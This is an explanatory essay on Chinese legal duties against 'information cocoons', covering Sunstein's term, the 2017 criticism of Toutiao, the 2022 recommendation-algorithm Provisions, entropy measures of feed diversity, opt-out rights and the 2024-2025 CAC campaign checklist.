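# Chinese legal duties against information cocoons, and whether they apply to chat assistants

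## What an information cocoon is and how China regulates the internet

A person is in an information cocoon (*xinxi jianfang* in Chinese) when most of the information they see matches the interests or views they already have. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the phrase to describe what people do to themselves once they can choose everything they read. In China it has become a regulatory term. Officials use it mainly about recommendation algorithms, which use a person's earlier clicks to pick their next article or video, and have told the companies that run them to prevent cocoons.

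What must a company do to satisfy China's legal duties against information cocoons? Do they still apply to chat assistants such as Doubao, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which write the information themselves instead of choosing among things other people wrote?

### Sunstein's phrase and its neighbours

Scholars disagree about when the phrase "information cocoon" first appeared. Qu and Xu (2026), in *解构“信息茧房”*, a survey study of Chinese app users, cite page 16 of Sunstein's *Republic.com*, from 2001. Liu, Wan and Yu (2024), in *信息与茧房*, a comparison of Chinese and foreign research, credit his *Infotopia*, from 2006, as several others do. The later date looks right, though the idea is older than the phrase. The abstract of *Republic.com* (2001) describes a "Daily Me", a personalised news diet limited to subjects that interest the reader and opinions the reader shares, but doesn't mention cocoons. Sunstein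 (2006), in *Infotopia*, warned that people with too much to read fall back on "comforting opinions that reaffirm our core beliefs", and Zuckerman (2006), in *Cass Sunstein's Infotopia*, a review from that November, described him as still worried about "ideological cocoons". The abstract of Sunstein's *Republic.com 2.0* (2007) uses both "information cocoons" and "echo chambers". Scholars may have confused the editions of *Republic.com*, since the third, from 2017, keeps most of the text of the first two, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*.

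The term "information cocoon" compares people to silkworms, which spin their own cocoons. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that people choose information that pleases them and gradually wrap themselves in it. Sunstein also pointed to people's own choices, telling the Harvard Gazette that "freedom of choice can produce self-sorting". He added that he would not call people more isolated than before, only that many of them like to isolate themselves. This account does not depend on algorithms, though they became central to it in China.

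Filter bubbles and echo chambers are defined by what causes them, while an information cocoon can have any of several causes. Suppose a woman in Shanghai wants to buy a flat and starts reading property news on her phone. The app registers her clicks and sends her more property news, and other subjects drop out of her feed. She is now in a filter bubble, a term the American activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011 for narrowing that an algorithm causes. She also joins a chat group of flat owners who all expect prices to rise and who forward one another articles that agree. The group is an echo chamber, which people build by choosing like-minded company and, as *Through the Newsfeed Glass* notes, can build offline too. An information cocoon is the narrowed condition she ends up in, whether the app, the chat group or her own habits caused it.

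*Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines this way, and *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) also treats the cocoon as the broadest of the three. Chinese scholars disagree on the definition, however. Liu and colleagues found that some define the cocoon by the algorithm that produces it, some by the user's own selectivity about content, and some only by the result.

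Researchers at Tsinghua University describe how an algorithm narrows a feed. The system recommends items that match what a person has already seen, and every click strengthens the match. But Ge and colleagues stress that a recommendation system can also introduce novelty, and that users search, change their minds and have experiences outside the app.

### Topics and viewpoints

The Shanghai flat-hunter's feed lacks two kinds of variety. Football results and recipes would add topic diversity, meaning variety in the subjects she sees. An article arguing that prices are about to fall would add viewpoint diversity, meaning variety in the positions people take on one subject. Either can increase without the other. Yang (2024), in *Information Cocoons on Social Media*, borrows phrases from research on how news media set the agenda to say that media influence both "what to think about" and "how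 to think about" it.

Topic diversity is much easier to count. Wang and colleagues count the distinct subject categories in a user's recommendation list and compute the list's entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the list in each category. A list of twenty property articles has an entropy of 0. Ten property articles and ten football articles give about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and five articles in each of four categories give about 1.39. The formula doesn't measure what the articles argue, so all the property articles in the most varied list could predict the same boom.

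Researchers who set out to study opinions can end up measuring topics instead. Wang and colleagues treat a high "click repeat rate" as a sign that a user's opinions are polarising, but the rate is the share of clicks that fall in categories the user has clicked before. By that measure, a person who opens the sports page every morning looks polarised. Qu and Xu surveyed 509 people using five items on the cocoon. One item is about seeing the same kind of topic in different apps, and another is about rarely meeting information that conflicts with one's beliefs, but Qu and Xu combined all five into a single score. The answers were closely correlated (a reliability coefficient of 0.945, where 1 is the maximum). People may experience the narrowing of topics and of opinions as one thing, or they may be bad at telling the two apart in their own feeds, and self-reports cannot show which.

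The difference matters in practice to a company ordered to widen its feeds. It can easily add recipes without controversy, but adding opposing opinions on a contested subject is difficult and controversial, especially in China.

### Toutiao and the missing editor

Chinese scholars have used the term "information cocoon" far more than scholars abroad. In November 2020, Liu and colleagues searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, and found 532 articles on information cocoons, the earliest from 2011. The same search in English in Web of Science, an international database, returned two. Differences in terminology explain part of this gap, since "echo chamber" returned 373 papers in Web of Science. The research also differed in emphasis. Western work studied Facebook and Twitter users who seek out political views they agree with, while Chinese work from 2016 focused on a single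 news app, Jinri Toutiao ("today's headlines"), and its algorithm.

Toutiao, founded by the engineer Zhang Yiming, gave each reader a different selection of news based on reading habits and personal data, instead of a shared front page. TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017) put its audience at 175 million monthly users in 2016, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it. Small differences could change the selection. A writer for Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, described a friend who flew into the city with two phones, one of which had not yet updated its location. The two phones showed him completely different news, including national news.

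On 6 July 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, criticised this way of distributing news in a commentary that the China Media Project (2017) translated as "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". The commentator, Lu Hong, complained that a reader who opens one article gets a screen full of similar ones with no right to refuse them. Many readers took the commentary as an attack on Toutiao. Lu granted that algorithms save readers time and push journalists to write about what audiences care about, but he objected, much as Sunstein does, that apps feed instinct, whereas people learn when "different viewpoints interact, or even face off".

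A harsher series followed on the newspaper's website in September. Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* describes the first instalment, published on 18 September under a title saying that algorithms must not decide content. Its pseudonymous writer charged that "the robot decides" what to recommend and to whom, based only on whether the item grabs attention. Much of the piece was about clickbait and scantily dressed models, for which Toutiao had already paid fines. The second instalment, published a day later, used the new term in its headline, which warned against letting algorithms trap readers in an "information cocoon". TechNode, reporting in English, translated the charge as an "echo chamber" and noted that the newspaper had singled out Toutiao's slogan, which promised that only the news you care about is a headline.

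The *People's Daily* wanted Toutiao to have an editor. Its September article proposed "human-machine melding", which Laskai takes as a far-off merger of minds and machines, though the Chinese phrase (*renji jiehe*) usually just means people and software working together. Zhang had already rejected the editor's role. In a December 2016 interview quoted by TechNode, he said that media companies have to educate people and promote values, and that Toutiao did neither "because we are not a media". His position was contentious because a newspaper editor in China answers to the Party and knows which stories belong on the front page, and Toutiao had replaced that editor with software that predicted clicks. One of Laskai's friends liked the app because it kept the "brainwashing media", meaning state media, out of his feed.

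Chinese officials share Sunstein's fear that cocoons will stop citizens from hearing each other, but they also fear that citizens will stop hearing the state. This second fear is explicit in Chinese scholarship on ideology. Gong (2019), in *基于“信息茧房”理论的意识形态话语权研究*, argues that cocoons weaken the gatekeeper and isolate the official ideology from its audience. Wan bases *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* on an instruction from Xi Jinping to use "mainstream value orientation", meaning the officially endorsed values, to control algorithms and guide public opinion better.

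The two fears call for different remedies. More official news in the flat-hunter's feed would add a topic and might fully address the second fear, but it wouldn't necessarily show her any opposing views. State media offer both remedies together. CCTV (2025), the state broadcaster, defined the cocoon as narrowed vision and fixed thinking after long exposure to uniform content. It then carried advice to seek out varied viewpoints and to check disputed information first with official media or professional institutions.

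By 2020, state media were using the technology too, and the argument was about who sets the algorithm's priorities. Researchers writing for the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed 26 people at 19 Chinese news and technology organisations in 2019 and 2020, and found that state-sponsored outlets regarded personalisation as key to their own relevance.

### Who makes the rules, and which ones carry fines

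The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of what appears online. It is a state agency, which the State Council, China's cabinet, put in charge of online content and its enforcement in 2014. Under a second name, the same staff are also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. The name on a document can be a clue to what kind of document it is. The 2022 Provisions, the main rules on recommendation algorithms, came out under the state name, while the notice that opened the 2024 campaign against cocoons came out under the Party name.

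Other ministries also take part when a subject falls under their authority. The draft of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* named only the CAC as enforcer, but the final version added the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

A company's legal risk depends heavily on the kind of document that contains a duty. Chinese law ranks these documents, and the Administrative Penalty Law specifies which kinds can establish penalties.

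| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Can it create a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Yes, including very large ones |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Measures on internet information services (2000) | Yes |
| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries | 2022 Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Yes, but small ones unless a higher law sets the penalty |
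| Guiding opinion or campaign notice | CAC, often with ministries | Campaign notice of November 2024 | No |
| National standard | National standards authorities | Technical standards for data and AI | Not by itself |

The maximum penalties fall steeply from the first row to the third. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. A ministry can write a fine into a departmental rule where no higher law sets one, but since 2021 such fines have had a general ceiling of 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where the conduct has harmed health or financial security. Those amounts are negligible for a company the size of ByteDance, which owns Toutiao.

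This is why Chinese rules begin by listing the laws they are based on. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) names three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the State Council's measures on internet information services. Under Article 2, any statute or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. If a company's conduct also breaks one of the laws the rule is based on, the regulator can impose the larger penalty in that law, but otherwise it can impose only the small fine the rule allows.

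Guiding opinions and campaign notices rank below all of these. A guiding opinion sets the direction of policy. In September 2021, according to another CSIS translation, the CAC and eight other departments announced that they would build a system for governing algorithms within about three years. A campaign notice is more specific. Li, Lei and Zhou (2025) report in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* that the November 2024 notice listed information cocoons among six targets and pressed companies to check themselves against it and make corrections.

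A few of China's national standards are mandatory, and breaking one can bring penalties under other laws. Most are recommendations, which companies follow because inspectors may use them to judge good practice.

Notices and recommended standards cannot make legal conduct punishable. Companies obey notices anyway because the agencies that sign them also enforce higher-ranking statutes and rules. These agencies can summon executives for a formal reprimand, order app stores to remove an app, or look more closely at how a company handles personal data, where violations carry large fines.

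## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

None of the 35 articles in the official Chinese text of the 2022 Provisions contains the term "information cocoon" (*xinxi jianfang*) or the usual Chinese words for diversity, *duoyang* and *duoyuan*. The August 2021 draft, which Stanford's DigiChina translated alongside the Chinese text in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), doesn't contain "information cocoon" either. A regulator that wants to punish a company for a narrow feed therefore has to show that the company broke some other duty.

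Officials were still worried about cocoons. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a commentary on the Provisions that CSIS translated, lists them with algorithmic discrimination and "algorithm black boxes" as problems that had drawn attention worldwide. The CAC's own announcement in January 2022 emphasized other problems. According to the *Qilu Evening News*, a Shandong newspaper, it named discrimination, overcharging of loyal customers and induced addiction, and warned of risks to "ideological security". But on 17 March, about two weeks after the Provisions took effect, the CAC included algorithm-induced cocoons in one of its ten enforcement goals for the year, as Global Times' *Cyberspace watchdog to rectify improper use of algorithms* (2022) reported.

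The Provisions are still in force, according to China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services (2022)* (2022). They apply to companies that use algorithms to supply information online in mainland China, whether through personalised feeds, rankings, search filters or courier dispatch systems. Article 2 also mentions "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the Provisions may cover chat assistants.

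### The articles that could apply to a narrow feed

If a man watches basketball clips every evening on a short-video app until it shows him little else, six articles of the 2022 rules could apply to his feed.

| Article | What the company must do | Bearing on a narrow feed | Fine in the Provisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Review its algorithms regularly and build no models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Indirect, since it targets overuse | Yes |
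| 10 | Manage user tags and keep illegal and harmful keywords out of them | Removes some interests and leaves lawful ones alone | Yes |
| 11 | Set up human intervention and user choice, and show mainstream-value content in prominent places | Adds official content to front pages and trending lists | No |
| 12 | Nothing compulsory: the article encourages removing duplicates, scattering similar items and making ranking rules clearer | Direct, but only for topics | No |
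| 14 | Avoid over-recommending, blocking information or rigging rankings to sway opinion or evade supervision | Probably none without such a purpose | Yes |
| 17 | Offer a non-personalised option or an off switch, and let users choose or delete their tags | Gives users a way out | Yes |

Article 8 would apply if the app's designers had built a model that used basketball to keep the man watching until two in the morning. If he watches for ten minutes and goes to bed, his feed may be just as narrow without the app violating the article. A varied feed can also be addictive, perhaps more than a narrow one.

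Even the duty to review algorithms is hard to enforce. According to the 2022 commentary on off switches that CSIS translated, a single banned post shows that a company's content checks failed. The effects of recommendation, however, show up only in statistics on many users over long periods, so an inspector would struggle to tell a serious review from a token one.

Article 10 covers user tags, which are closer to the cause of the problem. According to an estimate in the same commentary, an internet company holds thousands or tens of thousands of pieces of information on an ordinary user. From a phone model and a shopping list, for instance, it might derive the tag "considerable buying power". Companies must have rules for which interests they record, and they may not record keywords from illegal or harmful information. "Harmful" is a broad category in Chinese internet law. The CAC's 2020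 rules on the online content ecosystem extend it to exaggerated headlines, hyped-up scandals and vulgar material. Basketball doesn't fall into this category, so the app may tag the man as a fan and give the tag any weight. The draft would also have banned discriminatory or biased tags, but Toner and colleagues note that the final version dropped this ban.

Article 14 looks more promising because it uses the word "over-recommend" (*guodu tuijian*). It lists over-recommending with blocking information and manipulating trending lists as ways to interfere with what people see, and the sentence ends with acts that influence online public opinion or evade supervision. Toner and colleagues' translation puts a semicolon and an "or" before that ending, which makes over-recommending an offence in itself. The Chinese has only a comma there. The more natural reading is that a company may not over-recommend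 *in order to* influence public opinion or evade supervision, and a company that recommends basketball content to sell advertising is doing neither. The CAC and its partner ministries could still adopt the broader reading, since Article 34 gives them the power to interpret the rules.

### De-duplication and scattering

Only Article 12 deals directly with sameness in a feed. It encourages companies to use several techniques together, including *quchong* and *dasan*. Toner and colleagues translate *quchong* as "de-weighting", while Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, translates it as "deduplication". The character 重 can mean "weight" or "repeat", depending on its pronunciation, but *quchong* is the ordinary Chinese term for removing duplicates, so Huld's translation is correct. *Dasan* means breaking up a cluster and scattering the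 pieces.

A recommendation system can apply both techniques after it scores the available clips by how likely the user is to watch them. Suppose the basketball fan's ten highest-scoring clips are eight basketball clips, one cooking clip and one news item, and three of the basketball clips are copies of the same dunk from different accounts. De-duplication removes two of the three copies, and the clips with the next-highest scores replace them. Those will probably be about basketball too, so he sees less repetition but no wider a range of topics.

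A weak form of scattering changes only the order, so that the cooking clip and the news item break up the run of basketball, but he still gets the same ten items. A stronger form limits how many items on one topic may appear. With a cap of three, the system keeps the three best basketball clips and replaces the other five with items from further down its list, so the feed now has three basketball clips, three cooking clips, two news items and two travel clips.

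Entropy, the measure of variety that Wang and colleagues used, puts a number on the change. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an even split between two topics scores exactly 1. For the two feeds:

- Eight basketball, one cooking, one news: −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.92 bits
- Three basketball, three cooking, two news, two travel: −(2 × 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.97 bits

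The maximum score for four topics is 2 bits, so the capped feed is almost as varied as four topics allow. The company loses clicks because it has replaced five clips that its model rated highly with five rated lower.

A company could also raise the score without changing the feed. Suppose it splits "basketball" into three smaller topics, and the eight clips are three from the American league, three from the Chinese league and two from street games. The original feed now complies with the cap of three and scores about 2.17 bits, more than the feed with cooking and travel in it. Article 12 does not define a topic or set a target for variety, so its wording does not rule this out.

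This entropy also does not measure differences in viewpoint. Suppose both news items in the capped feed support raising the retirement age. If the company replaces one with an article against it, the entropy is still 1.97 bits, because the feed still contains two news items. To detect the difference, the company would have to label articles by the position they take and calculate a separate entropy from those labels. That entropy would be 0 bits for two supporting articles and 1 bit for one article on each side. The Provisions do not call for such labels, and the techniques in Article 12 work without them.

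The article also encourages companies to make their rules for search, ranking and display more transparent and easier to explain. There is some evidence that this could help. Qu and Xu surveyed users and found that those who thought their apps' algorithms were transparent reported weaker cocoons, partly because they searched more actively and met more varied information. But they measured perceived transparency, and a curious person may both look for explanations and read widely, so the result does not establish that publishing a ranking rule would make anyone's feed more varied.

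### The penalties, and how Article 12 lost its own

The August 2021 draft would have required companies to use de-duplication and scattering, and a company that refused to correct a breach would have risked a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. In the final version, the authorities changed "shall" (*yingdang*, in DigiChina's translation) to "encourage" (*guli*) and removed Article 12 from the list of articles that carry fines. Neither version specifies how varied a feed has to be, a question that a binding duty would have raised.

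In the final text, Articles 6 to 22 contain the rules on content and users' rights. Of these seventeen articles, only Article 12 appears in neither of the two penalty articles, 31 and 32.

Article 31 is the one with the fines. It covers:

- internal security systems (Article 7)
- algorithm reviews and addictive models (Article 8)
- databases for spotting illegal content, and the labelling of synthetic content (the first paragraph of Article 9)
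- user tags (Article 10)
- fake accounts and manipulated rankings (Article 14)
- telling users that an algorithm is at work (Article 16)
- the off switch and tag deletion (Article 17)
- complaints channels (Article 22)
- algorithm filing and the display of the filing number (Articles 24 and 26)

The English version in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, has the same articles, but Toner and colleagues' translation repeats Article 16 by mistake.

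Regulators first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction, so a company can usually avoid a fine by complying. They order it to suspend information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. For a large news or video app, the suspension would hurt far more than the fine because the app depends on new material.

Article 32 covers breaches of the duties to promote mainstream values (Articles 6 and 11) and to protect minors (Article 18), along with breaches of the rules on news licences, unfair competition, workers and pricing. It sets no fine of its own, so regulators have to look for a penalty in other laws, regulations or departmental rules.

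Companies still have reasons to take Article 12 seriously. Under Article 28, regulators inspect algorithms and set deadlines for fixing any "problems" they find, a looser word than "violations". Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms, with a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch, so the CAC already has a description of the system when it makes inquiries. The four agencies that issued the Provisions also issued the November 2024 campaign notice, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024).

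### The right to switch off personalisation

The authorities weakened the duty to vary feeds but strengthened users' right to turn off personalisation. In the draft, a company that failed to offer this option faced no fine under the rules, only any penalties in other laws. The final version allowed fines for breaching any part of Article 17, which includes the requirement to offer the option.

The right comes from Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Companies that use automated decisions to send people information or marketing must also offer an option that is not based on personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse. The law defines automated decision-making to include any program that analyses a person's habits or interests and then decides something, which fairly describes a personalised feed. Article 17 of the Provisions applied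 the right to recommendation services and added control over tags. In 2024 the State Council strengthened the right again in the Network Data Security Regulations.

| Rule | In force since | What users must get | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | November 2021 | A non-personalised option, or a convenient way to refuse | 1 million yuan; in serious cases 50 million or 5 per cent of turnover |
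| 2022 Provisions, Article 17 | March 2022 | A non-personalised option or a convenient off switch; the ability to choose or delete tags | 100,000 yuan, unless a higher law sets the penalty |
| Network Data Security Regulations, Article 42 | January 2025 | An off switch that is easy to understand, find and use; ways to refuse pushed information and delete tags | 1 million yuan |

A missing off switch can therefore cost a company far more than the 100,000 yuan in the Provisions, because under Article 31 the statute's penalties apply instead. In serious cases under the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can also fine the people responsible, including executives, up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a time. Users can sue a company that refuses a request to exercise their rights over their data, but they have no comparable right to a varied feed.

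The requirement that the switch be easy to find addressed an old complaint. In the commentary that CSIS translated, an IT worker describes testing the new switches in 2022 on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping app. Even though he was looking for them, he took some time to find the switches in several large apps. He suspected that companies preferred it that way, since a function most users cannot find might as well not exist. He proposed reversing the default, as European consent rules for cookies do, so that companies could personalise a feed only after the user had expressly agreed. Neither the Provisions nor the 2024 regulations require this.

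Even a prominent switch might do little about cocoons, because the user has to want to leave, and the basketball fan may be happy where he is. If he does switch personalisation off, the Provisions let the company decide what he sees instead. It could show everyone the day's most popular clips, which might be mostly basketball on the night of a championship final. Deleting the "basketball" tag is a more precise remedy, but Article 17 does not stop the app from adding the tag again after he watches a few more games. The draft would have let users revise their tags as well as delete them, which might have let him see less basketball without losing it entirely, but the authorities removed the word "revise" from the final version.

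### Variety and mainstream values

The Provisions impose much firmer duties to promote official values than to provide variety. Article 6 requires companies to uphold the mainstream value orientation and spread "positive energy", a common official phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to actively show content that fits this orientation on front pages, trending lists, selected-content pages and pop-up windows. Both articles use "shall", but the Provisions set no fine for breaching either.

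Both duties grew out of the content rules that took effect in March 2020. Under those rules, platforms "are encouraged to adhere to the mainstream value orientation" (translated in Hao 2024, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*). The rules list thirteen kinds of prominent place where such content should appear, including the default terms in search boxes and the suggested words in keyboard apps. The content includes Xi Jinping Thought, Party policy, economic achievements, socialist core values, and answers to public concerns that help guide people towards consensus. By 2022 the CAC required platforms to promote official values, which it had only encouraged in 2020. A draft had also required variety, but the final text only encourages it.

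Article 12 of the 2020 rules is also the precursor of the human intervention and user choice requirements in the 2022 Provisions. Under that article, platforms that personalise feeds must set up both, and their recommendation models must meet the requirements on illegal, harmful and mainstream content. Regulators can summon, warn and suspend a platform that breaks the article, so they have at least one departmental rule to rely on when applying Article 32 of the Provisions. It is unclear how far these penalties reach, because the 2020 rules only encourage mainstream content, and it is odd to punish a company for not doing something optional.

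The authorities may want variety only within an official boundary, which would reconcile it with mainstream values. On this reading, a feed may freely mix basketball, cooking, travel and approved news, but it should not mix political positions. Much in the Provisions fits this view. Article 13 bars companies from distributing news from organisations the state has not approved, which narrows the range of sources before any algorithm ranks them. The CAC's concern for ideological security fits too. In *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, Jufang Wang explains the difference from other countries by noting that liberal democracies try to balance action against harmful content with freedom of expression, whereas China's authoritarian political system has shaped what the state expects of platforms.

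Defenders of the rules would argue that public-interest curation broadens what people see. An algorithm that follows clicks, they would say, will keep showing a basketball fan basketball unless somebody chooses other things for him to see. Sunstein valued general newspapers and broadcasters for much the same reason, since they showed people stories they had not chosen. The commentary that CSIS translated treats upholding mainstream values and not building information cocoons as parts of one duty to use algorithms for good. In an interview with *China Electronics News*, an industry newspaper, the analyst Zheng Hao argued that reforming the industry had to begin with correct values. The paper also cited Su Hua, a co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, who had said that algorithms have values because there are people behind them. If so, a feed that follows clicks also reflects values, and the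 state is only replacing one set with another.

The argument for curation is sound as far as topics go. If an editor replaces two of the man's eight basketball clips with official news, his original feed becomes six basketball clips, three news items and one cooking clip, and its entropy rises from 0.92 to about 1.30 bits. He also learns something about public affairs that he would never have found through his own clicks.

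It is much weaker on viewpoints. The editor could fill both places with articles explaining why the government is right about the retirement age, and the company would have met its duty under Article 11. Every other user might see the same two articles. The Provisions do not forbid the company from adding a critical article from an approved source, but it would gain nothing under Article 12 by doing so, and it might have to explain to the CAC why the article was on its front page.

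## The 2024–2025 campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024 the four agencies behind the 2022 Provisions told companies to do what Article 12 only encourages. Their joint notice is dated 12 November. The CAC announced it on 24 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*, and the campaign ran until 14 February 2025. The campaign was part of a series the CAC calls *qinglang*, "clear and bright". Each one lasts a few weeks or months and covers one area, such as misleading account names or content over the Spring Festival holiday.

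The agencies left the Provisions as they were. They added a checklist and gave companies a deadline for measuring themselves against it.

### What the agencies demanded

Companies had to build a mechanism to prevent information cocoons, a task that Delilegal, a Chinese legal information site, lists first among the notice's main tasks. They also had to stop promoting highly homogenised content that fosters addiction, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese Authorities Take Action to Regulate Online Platform Algorithms*.

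In tech360.tv's wording, that ban covers only content that is both homogeneous and addictive, so, like Article 8, it probably doesn't cover the basketball fan if he watches for only ten minutes. The demand for a prevention mechanism does cover him, because it applies however long he watches. But it concerns the company's procedures, and a company can have a mechanism and still show him eight basketball clips out of ten.

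The campaign also targeted manipulated trending lists, algorithms that harm delivery workers, price discrimination against loyal customers, and a failure to use algorithms for users' good. Li (2024) reported in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* that the authorities also wanted companies to promote "healthy content" to protect children, the elderly and other vulnerable users. A platform could add science lessons to the basketball fan's feed to meet both this demand and the one against information cocoons, without exposing the fan to more diverse viewpoints.

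### The checklist

Cai Ming, of the Chinese law firm Guantao, explained the attached checklist to corporate clients in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide to complying with the campaign. The table lists the items Cai describes that relate to narrow feeds. Its last two columns show what an outsider could test for each item and the fines available under the laws and rules already described.

| What the checklist asks of a company | Can an outsider check it? | Does another rule carry a fine? |
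|---|---|---|
| Let users skip the screen that asks them to pick interests | Yes, by opening a new account | Not clearly |
| Show users the interest tags behind their recommendations, and let them manage the tags | Partly: the page is visible, but the company decides what appears on it | Yes, for choosing and deleting tags |
| Show fewer similar items after a user presses "not interested" | Yes, with test accounts | Not clearly |
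| Offer a convenient off switch that works at once, leaves the app usable and brings no frequent pop-ups asking users to turn recommendations back on | Mostly | Yes, for the switch itself |
| Tell users what personal information feeds the recommendations, and get their consent | Partly: the consent screen is visible, the actual data use is not | Yes |
| Have a mechanism against addiction, and summarise its results | No | Partly, through the ban on addictive models |
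| Have measures against cocoons, make content more varied, and summarise the results | No, as regards the measures and the summary | No |

The last row matters most for cocoons. According to Cai, the checklist gives de-duplication and scattering, the techniques in Article 12, as measures that platforms "should" (*ying*) have. The authorities thus returned to the demand in their 2021 draft without changing the rule. The checklist also contains the ordinary word for diversity, *duoyangxing*, which the Provisions lack.

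The items that an outsider can test most easily are mostly about controls, such as a skip button, a tag page or a switch. Other laws attach fines to several of these items. The duty to prevent cocoons is harder to test, and no other law attaches a fine to it. An outsider could record what an app shows to a set of test accounts and calculate the entropy, but would not know what score the company had to reach or which of its internal measures had produced the result.

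Even the controls are hard to judge. Suppose a tester sets up two accounts with the same viewing habits, presses "not interested" on several basketball clips in one, and then records the next 200 clips in each. Basketball makes up 60 per cent of the untouched feed and 45 per cent of the other. The company has reduced similar items, as the checklist asks, but nearly half of the feed is still basketball. Cai mentions no minimum reduction and no period over which it must last.

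The tag page has a different weakness, which is that it may not cover what the system has learned from a user's behaviour. Cai distinguishes interest tags, which a company offers to everyone from a fixed list, from profiles, which it builds from each person's behaviour. The rules on showing and managing tags fit the fixed list best. For profiles, Cai refers companies to the general law on personal information, which requires a clear purpose, the user's consent and, for sensitive data, separate consent. Many recommendation systems store a person's tastes as a long list of unlabelled numbers, so there may be no "basketball" entry to delete. The fan could find an empty tag page and still get basketball all evening, because the system has learned from how long he watches each clip.

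For the items that an outsider can't see, Cai advises companies to prepare evidence in advance. They should describe their anti-cocoon strategy in their algorithm filing documents, for example as a flow chart or in pseudocode, and keep the supporting records and data. If a company's flow chart shows a limit of three clips per topic, an inspector can ask for the logs and check whether the running system applies it. However, the company chooses both the limit and what counts as a topic.

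The agencies' requirements were much more exact for trending lists than for information cocoons. According to Cai, companies must log the time, the rankings and the data used to calculate each trending item's popularity. For cocoons, they must have measures and summarise how well these worked. Cai's account contains no minimum level of diversity, whether as a share of the feed, a number of topics or an entropy score. A minimum doesn't seem to have been introduced since. In September 2026, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization were still proposing, in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, that regulators encourage platforms to include "content diversity" among the indicators in their models, which would probably be unnecessary if platforms already had a legal minimum to meet.

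A regulator that wanted a threshold would first have to decide how to measure a cocoon. Entropy depends on how the company divides content into topics. *Development and Inspection of Algorithmic Information Cocoons Susceptibility Measurement Scale* points out that questionnaires depend on people's subjective feelings and miss the context. Its remedy is a 19-question scale of how susceptible a person is to cocoons. The scale may be useful to researchers, but it would be of little help to a regulator because it measures a trait of users, which a regulator can hardly order a company to change.

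### How a special campaign works

A campaign notice is usually an order from senior officials to junior ones, so the campaign reaches companies through the local officials who oversee them. A June 2026 notice on misleading account names, *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知*, follows the standard form. The CAC addressed it to the Party cyberspace offices of the provinces and of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms and towns in the region. The notice sets out the campaign's goals, lists four kinds of problem with examples of each, and ends with instructions to the local offices on how to supervise platforms.

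The 2024 campaign had three stages, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. Companies inspected themselves until 31 December, which left 37 days for a company that first heard of the campaign on 24 November. Officials verified the results in January, and an assessment took place by 14 February.

Beijing's cyberspace office started a local version of the campaign, which the financial news service Futu reported on the last day of the self-inspection period. Beijing matters more to the campaign than most places because ByteDance, Kuaishou and Weibo have their headquarters there. On 19 January, during the verification stage, the CAC opened its month-long Spring Festival campaign and told officials to watch recommendation functions more closely, as Cai notes.

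The CAC also set up an email address for public complaints about algorithms, which tech360.tv reported would stay open until 14 February. Complaints are a good way to find an app that repeatedly prompts people to switch personalisation back on. They are less likely to reveal that an app doesn't limit similar clips, because each user sees only one feed and may assume it reflects their tastes.

The agencies continued to act after the campaign ended. On 22 May 2025 the CAC published findings and further measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*. The same day Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu were among the platforms that had begun changing their systems. In November 2025 the Internet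 Society of China, an industry association, issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*, a standard for managing platforms' recommendation algorithms. It is a "group standard", which companies adopt voluntarily, so it does not make the checklist law either.

The CAC was still working on cocoons a year later. *源清流清乾坤朗*, a review in the November 2026 issue of its journal, describes how the agency has guided major platforms to add feedback buttons, tools for assessing and leaving a cocoon, and mechanisms for scattering content. Companies would therefore have been unwise to treat the 2024 campaign's checklist as expired after the closing date.

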